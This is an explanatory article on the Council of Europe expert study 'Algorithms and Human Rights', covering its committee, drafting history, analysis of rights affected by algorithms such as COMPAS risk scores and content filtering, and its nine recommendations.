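# The Council of Europe study "Algorithms and Human Rights" (2017)

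## What is the study, and who wrote it?

The Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) is an expert study of how automated data processing affects human rights and what governments might do about it. A committee of thirteen people prepared it in 2016 and 2017. It opens with questions disputed in those years about what Facebook shows in a news feed, who gets health insurance, and whom the authorities regard as a potential criminal or terrorist. It ends with nine conclusions.

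### The Council of Europe and its texts

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It has 46 member states today and had 47 while the committee was at work; Russia, which had an official on the committee, ceased to be a member in 2022. All members are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a 1950 treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has broken it. Complaints can be brought only against states, but states also have a "positive obligation" to protect rights, which includes protecting individuals from private parties such as Facebook and Google. The committee explained this obligation in a second text it was drafting alongside the study, which is reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017) of the committee's last session.

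Council of Europe texts differ in legal weight. A convention binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation is non-binding advice to member governments from the Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body where those same governments sit. A recommendation still carries some weight, because governments have agreed on the wording and the organisation follows up on what members do with it. An expert study carries less. In December 2017 the study's parent committee finished two years of work that had produced two draft recommendations and three studies. It sent the drafts to the Committee of Ministers for possible adoption, while the studies are just listed among the results in the Council of Europe's *Significant achievements for CDMSI 2016-2017 mandate* (2017).

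*Algorithms and Human Rights* is one of those three studies. According to a notice at the front, its opinions are "the responsibility of the authors" and may differ from official policy. Quoting it as the Council of Europe's position therefore misrepresents its status.

### Mandate and members

Governments requested the study. For 2016 and 2017, the Committee of Ministers asked its Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), on which each member state has one vote, to study the "human rights dimensions" of automated data processing, "in particular algorithms", and the possible regulatory implications, among other tasks. The Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference 2016-2017* (2015) assigned the work to a new subordinate body, the Committee of Experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET). An internet intermediary is a company, such as a search engine or a social network, that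 connects users or carries, hosts, ranks or finds other people's content.

MSI-NET's first and main task was to draft a recommendation on the roles and responsibilities of intermediaries, which the ministers adopted on 7 March 2018, as Agence Europe reported in *First guidelines of the Council of Europe on rights and responsibilities*. The study on algorithms was its second. The terms of reference asked for independent members with expertise in freedom of expression, privacy and internet policy, and did not mention computing. They provided for four two-day meetings, 34,500 euros a year for meeting costs such as travel and interpreters, and half the time of two staff. The committee worked from other people's research and did no experiments or surveys of its own.

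Seven of the thirteen seats were for member states and six were for independent experts. The CDMSI voted on the state seats in December 2015 and left the others to the Secretary General, Thorbjørn Jagland, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report* (2015). One of Jagland's choices was Bertrand de La Chapelle, who ran an organisation concerned with jurisdiction online, according to Internet & Jurisdiction's *I&J Executive Director participates in finalization of Council of Europe draft recommendation* (2017). Only five members on the final list hold posts in a ministry or public agency (in Germany, Latvia, Russia, Slovenia and Switzerland), so governments must have filled two of their seven seats from outside the civil service.

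Most of the others were legal scholars. Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor in Hamburg, was the chair, and Karmen Turk, a practising lawyer in Tallinn, was vice-chair. Ben Wagner was the rapporteur, the member who does the drafting. He directed the Centre for Internet & Human Rights at the European University Viadrina when the work began, and was an assistant professor at an institute for management information systems in Vienna when it ended. No member worked in machine learning, and Wagner's post in Vienna was about the closest any of them came to a computing job.

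The members seem to have felt such a gap. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016) of the first session records a call for more participation by intermediaries and by "the technical community". Facebook, Google and Twitter had all sent apologies for that session. Facebook sent someone to the second, but the attendance lists for the third and fourth include no platform companies.

### From first meeting to publication

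At that first session, on 17 and 18 March 2016, the committee named Wagner as rapporteur, and some of the other members offered to help in a small working group. They also listed topics to cover: content filtering, search engines, discrimination, the fight against terrorism, profiling, surveillance, cloud providers, mobility and elections. Apart from discrimination, these are uses of algorithms or places where people encounter them. Wagner's first draft, *Draft Report on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (2016), dated 12 September, broadly followed this list. When the members discussed it at the end of the month, they wanted to know which rights were at stake in each case. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016) of the second session, they also struggled to define an algorithm while the technology kept changing.

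The second draft, Wagner's *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (2017), followed on 20 February 2017 and examined the subject one right at a time. The committee discussed it in March and settled the last two chapters at its final meeting, on 18 and 19 September 2017. In September 2016, members had generally favoured consulting other committees and stakeholders on both the study and the draft recommendation. The public consultation in summer 2017 was on the draft recommendation and drew 23 sets of detailed comments, but the Council of Europe meeting report mentions no such consultation on the study.

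Publication took another six months, and the Council of Europe announced *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) on 22 March 2018. Because of this delay, some footnotes date the study to 2017 and others to 2018. Its document number, DGI(2017)12, comes from 2017, when the committee finished the text, while the imprint is dated March 2018. A library record for the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and human rights* (2018) includes both years. The study is also credited in different ways. Delft University of Technology catalogues it as Wagner, Schulz and colleagues' *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) and names all thirteen members, whereas a republished extract from it, Schulz's *Internet Intermediaries, Human Rights, and Extremist Content*, credits "Wolfgang Schulz and colleagues".

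### What the committee meant by an algorithm

The committee acknowledged that "algorithm" means different things to mathematicians, media scholars and politicians, then borrowed two definitions. Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar, described algorithms in 2014 as "encoded procedures for transforming input data into a desired output" using specified calculations, and added that they need not be software. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who works on computing and journalism, defined an algorithm in 2015 as "a series of steps undertaken in order to solve a particular problem" or reach a defined outcome. Both definitions are wide enough to include a points table that a housing officer works through in pencil.

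The committee narrowed the Council of Europe study to digital algorithms that affect the public at large, mainly those that make decisions with implications for human rights. It excluded software that runs manufacturing processes and other routine tasks. It included programs that prepare a decision for a person to sign because, in its view, the line between these and programs that decide alone is blurred in practice.

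The committee identified automation, data analysis and adaptability as three traits of algorithms that are important for human rights. At a bank, for example, automation means that software replaces the loan officer, usually because there are too many applications or because the bank expects fewer mistakes. The committee thought the results were usually hard to predict and the logic hard to explain afterwards. Data analysis means that the software looks for correlations in past loans, not causes. It may show that borrowers in one district default more often without showing why. The committee warned that the data set may contain hidden bias that nobody will find by analysing the algorithm.

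Adaptability is a system's ability to work out new decision rules from data, which is what machine learning does. The committee's examples include fraud prevention and search engines that correct spelling. It observed that such systems may reach solutions "impossible for a human being to grasp", and that rules for holding anyone to account are harder to design if an operator cannot predict an outcome. Wagner's second draft listed adaptability but gave it no section, and the members agreed to add one only in March 2017, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017) of the third session.

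### The decision process and the code

The committee then argued that "the decision-making processes around algorithms" need scrutiny, rather than "the algorithms themselves", a view that shapes the whole study. A piece of mathematics harms nobody's rights until someone applies it to people. People choose its purpose, build their own norms and values into it and decide how to use its output, and in that sense algorithms are "social constructs". The committee therefore thought it too simple to blame the algorithm or to propose giving up computers.

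Much of the argument rests on two examples. The first is Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated levels of influenza from what people typed into the search engine. People were very enthusiastic about it in 2011, but its predictions later proved far less accurate than its promoters had claimed. The committee took this as a case of people trusting a forecast because a computer had made it. The second example is a person who decides whether to remove a post from a social network after software has proposed an answer. The person may lack the time, context or skills to judge the case, and so will often "rubber stamp" the proposal. Although a human has formally made the decision, someone harmed by a bad one who asks for reasons will not get useful ones, which weakens the right to an effective remedy.

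The same risk score affects a person's rights differently depending on whether an official has time to weigh it as one piece of evidence or has only thirty seconds per file. An auditor who read only the code would miss this difference, because the code is the same in both cases. The committee had a sound reason for keeping people involved. Drawing on work by Schulz and Kevin Dankert, it noted that humans rely on tacit knowledge and can spot the exceptional case that a rule covers but should not. However, it also wrote that no human being will be able to give a reasoned argument for a particular decision, whether fully or partly automated, which is plainly too strong for simple systems. An official can explain a points table line by line, whether it is on paper or on a screen.

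The claim is hardest to defend for learned models. Hand-written rules are in the code, but the code of a machine-learning system mostly describes how to learn, and the rules are a large set of numbers produced from the training data. Suppose such a model marks down applicants from one district because officials used to do so. Even if the office using it had trained staff, ample time and a right of appeal, its staff would still see a score without a reason, and any single decision might look plausible. To find the fault, somebody has to test the model itself, for instance by running it on many cases with known outcomes and comparing its errors across groups. The committee's contrast between the algorithm and the process around it leaves unclear where this kind of check belongs.

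Google Flu Trends supports the same conclusion. People believed its forecasts too readily, and this was a failure of perception, as the committee argued. But the forecasts were also wrong, whether or not anyone believed them.

One could defend the committee by counting human decisions, such as choosing the training data and deciding when a model is good enough, as part of the process. The Council of Europe study does mention designers' discretion over training data and false positives. But if "process" includes everything people do to build a model, very little is left to contrast with it, and the advice no longer tells an inspector where to look. The committee had most of what it needed for a better formula. It warned about hidden bias, and in the chapter on transparency it conceded that with machine learning even the full source code may not be enough, and that people need an actual explanation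 of how a result came about. It then returned to the decision-making process, arguing that nobody can meaningfully study algorithms outside their social and organisational context.

Wagner's second draft suggests that the committee's members never quite settled the matter. The draft located the problem with supposedly neutral predictions in how people perceive and interpret them. The final text adds the design of the algorithms, which is a real concession. On opacity, the text moved the opposite way. The draft attributed it in particular to "learning capacities" that hide both the pattern of decision-making and its rationale. The published version calls opacity a "frequent design choice" and not a technical necessity, which is hard to reconcile with its description, a page earlier, of machine-made solutions that may be beyond human grasp. The committee's claim holds up well as a warning against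 auditing only the code, but as a general rule about where to look for errors, it fits hand-written software much better than learned models.

### What the study leaves out

The committee acknowledged that it had not discussed the right to life in connection with smart weapons and drones, or with health and related research. It also acknowledged that it had not explored how algorithms' sorting of views and opinions might affect freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It raised some ethical questions without trying to answer them, such as how a self-driving car should choose between the life of a child and that of an elderly person. It concluded that there was "far too little information available to make well-founded decisions" on the topic.

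The Council of Europe was less careful about these limits when it publicised the study. Its July 2018 web page, *Algorithms* (2018), lists the right to life first among the affected rights, as does the study's own introduction. Yet the committee had left out weapons and health, two of the areas where that right is most obviously at stake.

The study's most consequential omission is a detailed treatment of the technology. In its introduction, the committee named big data processing, machine learning, artificial intelligence and the internet of things as subjects that would need more detailed research. The study discusses machine learning in a short section on adaptability and in some remarks under transparency and accountability, but it has no chapter on AI. By the time the study appeared, the Council of Europe had already given that subject to another group, MSI-AUT, an expert committee on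 automated data processing and "different forms of artificial intelligence". MSI-AUT first met on 6 and 7 March 2018, according to the Council of Europe's *First meeting of the MSI-AUT on algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018).

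## Which human rights did the study find at risk, and how strong was its evidence?

The committee's longest chapter discusses the Convention's rights one at a time, and its legal reasoning is mostly careful. The evidence is patchier, because much of it came from the United States or from newspapers, and the committee rarely described the methods of the research it cited.

### Fair trial

Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing and the presumption of innocence. One of the committee's main worries here was predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The software learns from police records, which show where officers looked for crime as well as where it occurred. If police send patrols back to the same streets because of a forecast, the officers there will record more offences, and the next forecast will seem better founded than it is. The committee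 added that police may fail to recognise prejudice in the output of a program they consider neutral.

The mechanism is plausible, but the Council of Europe study contains no measurements from a European police force, and the committee admitted that it did not know how common such decisions were. Article 6 also fits the problem poorly, because most of its guarantees begin when someone faces a criminal charge, and using a map to decide where to patrol does not involve charging anyone.

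Risk scores in court are a better fit. Here the committee invoked "equality of arms", the principle that neither side may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case, but did not explain how a risk score violates it. The explanation is in one of the committee's own sources, a 2016 report by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica on COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions and told the reporters that education and employment were among the factors, but kept the calculations secret. A defendant therefore cannot challenge the formula as they could cross-examine a witness. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* also suggests that COMPAS scores often contain computation errors, which the defence would struggle to spot without seeing the calculations.

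The investigation became famous for its findings on race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' scores with their records over the next two years. COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but violent reoffending only 20% of the time. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

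The committee quoted ProPublica's verdict that the software was "biased against blacks" but did not mention two replies that disputed it. Northpointe replied in 2016 that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the charge of bias, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. The committee also presented ProPublica's verdict as a finding about parole software, although most of the defendants had answered the questionnaire when they were booked into jail.

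Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. In each group, a score flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 of whom reoffend, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't, or 40%. In the second it flags 20 people, 12 of whom reoffend, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 who don't, or 10%. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that the conflict is general. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the score is imperfect, the groups cannot have the same share of flagged people who reoffend, the same share of reoffenders missed and the same share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged.

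ProPublica's data was also flawed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1%, when the correct figure was 36.2%. The mistake affects how often a high score proves right, but it has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica compared, so the racial gap in those rates is real. Whether that gap amounts to bias depends on which kind of equality the law requires, and a committee made up largely of lawyers was well placed to address that question.

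The committee's other courtroom example was software that it said could predict the Strasbourg court's decisions with 79% reliability. It called this "relatively low" and concluded that it was premature to think of replacing judges. The figure comes from *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* by Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016). They took 584 cases on torture, fair trial and private life, half of them violations, so guessing would score 50%. They turned the text into counts of short word sequences and clusters of related words, then trained a standard classifier on nine tenths of the cases at a time and tested it on the rest. Their best combination, which used the word clusters and the section of each judgment on the circumstances of the case, averaged 79%.

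The program read judgments the Court had already written, so the text could have revealed the result. Aletras and colleagues removed the section announcing the result. They acknowledged that they used judgments as a stand-in because they had no access to applications or briefs, and that the Court might have described the facts to suit its conclusion. But other traces of the result seem to have remained. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that the data still included arguments by the Court that referred to the outcome. The word clusters also suggest that traces remained. The one that counted most towards predicting a violation of the ban on torture includes "damage", "compensation" and "pecuniary", which the Court uses when it awards money to applicants who have won, although these words could also come from earlier proceedings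 in national courts.

Medvedeva and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing predictions for the same set of cases based on either the facts in the final judgment or the summary that the Court sends to the government, often years before it rules. On cases decided in 2019, one model was right 92% of the time when it used the judgments and 65% when it used the early summaries. Answering "violation" every time would have been right 58% of the time. Part of the drop may be because the early summaries give only the applicant's side. The advantage of using judgments disappeared for cases decided in 2020, and the researchers could not explain why.

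The same weakness is common in research on predicting court decisions. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used suitable data. Newer models have not settled whether software can predict decisions. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts from 22 Strasbourg judgments on freedom of expression, and it was right in 77% to 82% of them, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%. The committee was right to want to keep human judges, but its 79% figure measured how well software could recognise a decision that judges had already made.

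### Privacy

The committee's main concern under Article 8, which protects private life, was profiling. Websites record browsing, phones transmit their location, and data brokers combine this data into profiles that an insurer or employer may use for purposes the person never had in mind. The committee cited 2012 research at Berkeley that found trackers invisible to users had spread as more people deleted their cookies.

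The study's more original point was that two harmless facts about a person, set against a large enough data set, can "breed" and produce information that nobody disclosed, which the committee called "baby data". For instance, a change in someone's shopping and a change in their sleep might together suggest a pregnancy. Consent works badly because people can agree to share each fact without knowing what conclusion the facts will lead to. A right to correct errors does not help much either if the conclusion is true.

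The committee cited a Stanford press release about research at Cambridge and Stanford, which reported that computers judge personality better than friends and family do. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but later research has strengthened it. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of real Reddit users, and the models inferred traits such as location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy. The committee had imagined data brokers with huge databases, but anyone with a chatbot can now make some of the same inferences.

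### Discrimination

Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. The committee distinguished direct discrimination, where a decision is based on a forbidden ground such as ethnicity, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages one group more than others without good justification. It thought software might avoid direct discrimination better than people do, since an interviewer cannot help noticing a candidate's age or skin colour. It worried more about proxies, which are permitted pieces of information that correlate closely with a forbidden one.

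In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications, 500 from an ethnic minority and 500 from the majority. Its software is not given applicants' ethnicity. It has learned that people in one district default more often, so it refuses everyone who lives there and accepts everyone else. Of the 200 applicants from that district, 160 belong to the minority. The lender therefore refuses 32% of minority applicants (160 of 500) and 8% of majority applicants (40 of 500).

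The difference in default rates may be real. If 20% of borrowers in the district default, whatever their ethnicity, against 10% elsewhere, the lender has a reason for caution, but it has also turned away 128 minority applicants who would have repaid. A court might ask whether checking each applicant's income would have protected the lender just as well. Deleting the address might change little if the software can work out the district from where people shop. Not recording ethnicity prevents direct discrimination, but it also hides indirect discrimination, because the lender cannot calculate the 32% and the 8%.

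The committee's own example was bail, where a score may count earlier arrests against a defendant even though the police made some of them because of the defendant's race. This further complicates the COMPAS dispute, because both sides judged the score against police records. Elsewhere the committee's evidence was weaker. It relied on press reports about biased software and asserted without a source that search engines rank advertisements from small firms in poorer neighbourhoods below those of large companies.

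Article 14 applies only alongside another Convention right, so it may not cover a private loan at all. The refused applicant would probably have a stronger claim under national equality law.

### Freedom of expression

Under Article 10, a state may restrict speech only if the restriction is prescribed by law, serves a listed aim and is necessary in a democratic society. According to the committee, algorithms affect freedom of expression by determining what people find and by helping platforms remove content.

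Few people see a page that a search engine ranks low, and a feed based on a user's past preferences may create a "filter bubble" in which they see mostly opinions they agree with. The committee conceded that the evidence for such bubbles in Europe was "mixed" and that people usually get their news from several sources. It used stronger language in the chapter on elections, warning of "momentous effects" on democracy, but again admitted that the actual impact was hard to determine.

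The committee also raised the idea of a right to see search results or a social media feed without personal targeting. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is similar. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. This is narrower than the "unbiased" version the committee had in mind, because a feed without profiling still ranks some items above others.

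The committee was concerned that governments were asking companies to remove content that the governments could not lawfully remove themselves. Its main example was Europol, the EU's police agency, which set up a unit in July 2015 to report extremist material to platforms. According to the study, the unit processed 11,000 messages on 31 platforms in its first year, and the platforms reportedly removed 91.4% of the content. Europol reported material that broke a platform's terms of service as well as material that broke the law. When a company deletes a lawful post after such a report, no court has checked whether the deletion complies with Article 10.

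The 91.4% figure does not show how often this happened. Platforms may have complied because the referrals were sound or because they came from the police, and the committee had no count of how many referred posts were lawful. The figure is also weak evidence about algorithms, since Europol was only starting to automate its referrals.

The committee had a stronger argument against a general duty to monitor. A platform cannot find every illegal post without examining every post, so the duty would put all users under surveillance and make some keep quiet. Filters also make mistakes, and when illegal posts are rare, most of the posts a filter blocks can be legal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 posts in a million are illegal and that a filter judges 99% of posts correctly. It will catch 99 illegal posts and block 9,999 legal ones. The committee added that algorithms could not detect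 irony or critical analysis. That was fair in 2017, but language models have since become much better at both, and the case against monitoring now rests more on surveillance than on filter errors.

The committee cited a 2016 judgment against Hungary as legal authority. In it, the European Court of Human Rights used the words "excessive and impracticable" about demands on websites to police comments. The committee read the judgment too broadly, as covering any obligation to filter or remove certain comments. A year earlier, in *Delfi v. Estonia*, the same court had accepted that a news site could be liable for failing to promptly remove clearly unlawful comments. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out a general duty to monitor, as the committee wished, but this does not show that the committee influenced the Act, because the EU had had such a rule since 2000 and the committee cited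 it.

On freedom of assembly (Article 11), the committee warned that the data that protesters leave on social media can help the authorities identify them, but it described arrests before a protest as only a theoretical possibility.

### Elections

Article 3 of Protocol 1 requires states to hold free elections for their legislatures. The European Court of Human Rights has generally not applied it to referendums, so it largely does not cover the Brexit vote, one of the study's main examples.

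The committee's best evidence was an experiment on Facebook during the US congressional elections of 2 November 2010. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised trial on 61 million users, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98% of them saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed. This "social message" showed how many of their friends had voted and had a button to report that they had voted too. Small comparison groups saw either a message without the information about friends or no message.

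Users who saw the social message were 0.39% more likely to vote. The researchers estimated that it brought out 60,000 voters directly and 340,000 in total, including people influenced by their friends, in an election with about 82 million votes. Scientific American reported that only the closest friends influenced whether users voted.

All these figures concern turnout. The message favoured no party, and the researchers did not measure which candidates people chose. The committee made this unclear by writing that users learned "how their friends had said they had voted", which sounds like a choice of candidate. A platform could still affect the result of a close election by sending such a message only to people likely to support one side. The experiment therefore supports the committee's limited conclusion that platforms can "in principle" influence elections.

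The study was less cautious about manipulation. It said "recent research" suggested that elections may go to whoever has the most efficient technology for manipulating voters. The footnote cites a May 2017 newspaper article in the *Guardian* about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that claimed to target voters by personality. In another footnote, the study called the firm's role in the 2016 US election "heavily disputed".

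The UK Information Commissioner later investigated and told Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had not been involved in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU. She also found that its methods were mostly common and that some of its staff had doubted their accuracy. Her office did support the privacy complaint, fining Facebook £500,000 in 2018 for failing to protect users' data. Her findings did not undermine the committee's observation that political advertising on television was subject to rules, while the targeting of voters online had no equivalent.

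Later research has also cast doubt on the idea that personal targeting is what makes political messages dangerous. In three experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, 19 language models argued political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue did so by up to 27%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments measured opinions, not votes, but they suggest that a model's persuasiveness depends more on supplying many claims, true or false, than on having personal information about the voter.

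## What did the study recommend, and how did its position change?

The committee thought it had little information, and its recommendations reflect that. It asked states to refrain from something in only one of its nine conclusions. In most of the others, it called for research, explanations and checks.

### The nine conclusions

"Algorithms and Human Rights" recommends that governments and other public bodies answer for decisions they base on algorithms (conclusion 2) and work with the regulators of banking, insurance and other sectors on specific standards (conclusion 7). It also recommends that they not impose a general duty on internet companies to monitor content automatically, because of the effects on privacy and free speech (conclusion 6).

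Conclusion 4 is mainly for organisations that use or build the software. The committee wanted those using it to give the public accessible explanations, and developers to make people aware of possible biases. Public bodies and independent organisations should both support research (conclusion 1), and everyone with a stake should help create new institutions and networks for assessing algorithms (8). The Council of Europe should continue the work and develop standards for its members (9).

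The remaining two conclusions are less clear about who should act. In conclusion 3, the committee called for close monitoring of new technology, especially in elections, and suggested experimental regulation so long as someone tracked its effects. In conclusion 5, it called for certification and auditing to ensure that automated systems comply with human rights. It did not specify who should set up such a scheme, or whether an organisation could use an uncertified system.

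Under Conclusion 2, the most demanding, a public authority should carry out a human rights impact assessment before using algorithmic decision-making in any area of public administration. It should investigate how the system may affect people, prevent or reduce the harm, and afterwards be answerable for the results. The wording is weaker on redress for people harmed by a decision, where the adoption of mechanisms to provide it "should be encouraged". This is odd, because elsewhere the committee treated redress as a Convention right.

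The committee also wrote that it is critical to keep automation out of some key areas where it is inappropriate. None of the nine conclusions identifies any of these areas.

### Transparency and the right to an explanation

The committee thought companies were unlikely to publish their algorithms, which they regard as valuable property. Publication would also be of limited use. Google changed its algorithm hundreds of times a year, so a published copy would soon be out of date, and people could use it to manipulate search results. With machine learning, even the complete source code may not explain a decision.

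The committee's alternative was "effective transparency", meaning disclosure that helps people understand or scrutinise a system. Disclosing more data does not always help and can even get in the way. The committee suggested disclosing which variables a system uses, what goals it is optimised for, its training data, the average and spread of its results, and the amount and type of data it processes. Goals and training data were late additions, missing from both of Wagner's drafts.

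The additions were good. A lender's list of variables might show that it considers applicants' addresses, but not whether it wants to minimise defaults or maximise profit. Those two goals can favour different applicants. Averages are less useful unless the lender breaks them down by group. A single acceptance rate for all applicants would hide the indirect discrimination that the committee feared, but the committee did not ask for separate figures.

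The committee cited a credit-scoring ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, dated 28 January 2014, to show how the law protects algorithms. The court held that a credit agency had to reveal the data behind a person's score but could withhold its algorithm as a business secret. A person could therefore correct a wrong address without learning whether it had affected the score.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, seemed to offer more. It gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but scholars disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. The committee grew more cautious as the debate went on. Wagner wrote in September 2016 as if the right existed, but by February 2017 called it "possible". The published study describes its scope as "heavily contested".

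The EU's Court of Justice resolved much of this dispute on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of how the check had actually used the personal data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests.

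A credit agency in the EU can therefore no longer reject a customer's request just by calling its formula a secret, although the customer may still never see the formula. The right is also limited to decisions that count as automated under the GDPR, though the Court had interpreted this broadly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

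Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whose work the committee cited, argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people needed. Individuals seldom have the time or expertise to use one, and they saw more promise in impact assessments and certification. They were criticizing the GDPR debate, but their argument also applies to the committee's call for accessible explanations. The best reply is that the committee did not rely on explanations alone, since conclusions 2 and 5 place the burden on public bodies and auditors. A person who wants to appeal also still needs to know the reasons for a decision.

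### Accountability and remedy

Under the committee's definition of accountability, someone responsible for harm must justify it or compensate for it. This assumes they had some control over the harm, but with algorithms control is often split. A developer may not know how customers will use a program, and a hospital or bank that buys it may not understand how it works, so each can plausibly blame the other.

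The committee asked whether product liability law should cover software but did not answer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive now covers software, but it compensates for harms such as injury and property damage, not for an unfair refusal of a loan. Conclusion 2 avoids this problem for public bodies by making them responsible for their decisions, whoever wrote the software. This gives them a reason not to buy programs they cannot explain.

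Article 13 of the Convention entitles anyone whose rights have been violated to an effective remedy before a national authority. According to the committee, this implies a reasoned decision on the individual case, which automated complaints systems may not provide. On social media, the software may refer a post to a person only after many users have complained about it. The committee contrasted this with the case of a member of the European Parliament whose video of a debate on torture was removed by YouTube. YouTube restored the video within hours of a complaint, and Google apologised publicly. The committee doubted that everyone gets such attention.

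The committee accepted that software could handle the first stage of a complaint. The complainant must then be able to seek a higher level of internal review and, after that, go to court. The committee did not expressly say that a human must conduct the internal review, but its argument supports this. If a filter has misclassified a joke as a threat, running it again will probably repeat the mistake, whereas a person may catch it. A court is necessary because a company reviewing its own decision has an interest in the outcome.

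None of this helps people who do not know a decision has been made about them. On secret surveillance, the committee cited *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that remedies are less effective if the authorities never notify the person concerned.

### Slot machines and audits

Governments already regulated some algorithms in detail. In Australia and New Zealand, makers of slot machines had to submit their software to regulators before customers could play. The technical standard capped a game's "nominal standard deviation", a measure of how widely its payouts vary, at 15. It also prescribed how to compute a digital fingerprint of the software, which lets inspectors check that a casino machine is running the approved version.

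In 2016 Wagner used this example to rebut the claim that regulating algorithms is impossible. In the final Council of Europe study, the committee kept the example but doubted that such methods would work across the many changing areas where people use algorithms. It thought licensing works where experts know the quality standards of their field.

That objection is fair for a search engine, which changes constantly and has no agreed measure of a fair result, but it is weaker for a scoring formula that a ministry writes once and uses for years. Regulators could inspect such a formula in advance and check later that nobody had altered it, though they would still have to argue about what makes it fair. The committee also cited a provision of German data protection law that came closer to what public bodies need. It required businesses to use a scientifically proven method if they calculated someone's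 likely behaviour to decide on a contract.

The committee mentioned zero-knowledge proofs as a way to audit secret software. These let a company prove mathematically that its program has a certain property without revealing the program. A bank could prove, for instance, that it had applied the same rule to every applicant. However, someone must first decide which properties matter, and proof that the bank applied a rule consistently would not show that the rule was fair.

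The committee also cited the car emissions scandal as a warning about software without adequate independent scrutiny. Volkswagen's cars had passed official tests because their software detected when a test was under way and reduced emissions only then. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. For conclusion 5, this means that a certificate issued before use is not enough, and auditors must also check what a system does in practice.

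### From the first draft to the final text

Wagner's first draft ended with ten recommendations, eight of them for governments. Versions of some survived, including those on work with sector regulators, redress and the rejection of general monitoring. The boldest, which did not survive, called on governments to make every automated decision-making system in the public sector "fully transparent" and to give the people affected all the information they needed to scrutinise and audit it.

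But Wagner also wrote that anyone who used the draft to justify regulating the development of algorithms or other code would be misreading it. He thought restricting people's freedom to research, develop and test software would gravely infringe their freedom of expression and thought. The two positions are compatible because a government can disclose how its own software works without telling anyone else what code to write.

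The second draft had no list of recommendations. Wagner repeated the denial in slightly milder terms and urged "extreme care" with direct regulation, which he thought was the approach most likely to make problems worse. At their last meeting, the members agreed instead to finish with "concrete proposals for action by member states", according to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 4th meeting* (2017).

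The published Council of Europe study omits both the demand for full transparency and the denial. It adds impact assessments but greatly weakens the duty to inform, and now institutions "should be encouraged" to explain their procedures and decisions. The committee wrote that "regulatory restraint" was warranted at this stage and that greater transparency and accountability were better first steps. A few pages later, it wrote that states should devise effective accountability mechanisms and not leave this to private companies.

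These positions are compatible if restraint means only that states should not dictate how programmers write code. The text partly supports this reading, because the committee also wanted general rules that do not depend on a particular technology. But the text presented transparency as an alternative to regulation, and private companies often won't be transparent without regulation. A company that considers its algorithm a trade secret is unlikely to disclose much about it unless the law requires it. Certification that ensures compliance with human rights also looks much like the licensing that the committee doubted would transfer.

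The case for restraint is that regulators who understand little about a technology may write bad rules, and that governments may abuse the power to write them. The committee recalled that a British police unit had tried and failed to get Facebook to give all users the unit's reporting button by default. A state that can dictate a platform's features for a good purpose can also abuse that power. This is a strong argument against letting governments design news feeds, but it has little force for governments' own software, where the committee would have done better to keep Wagner's original demand.

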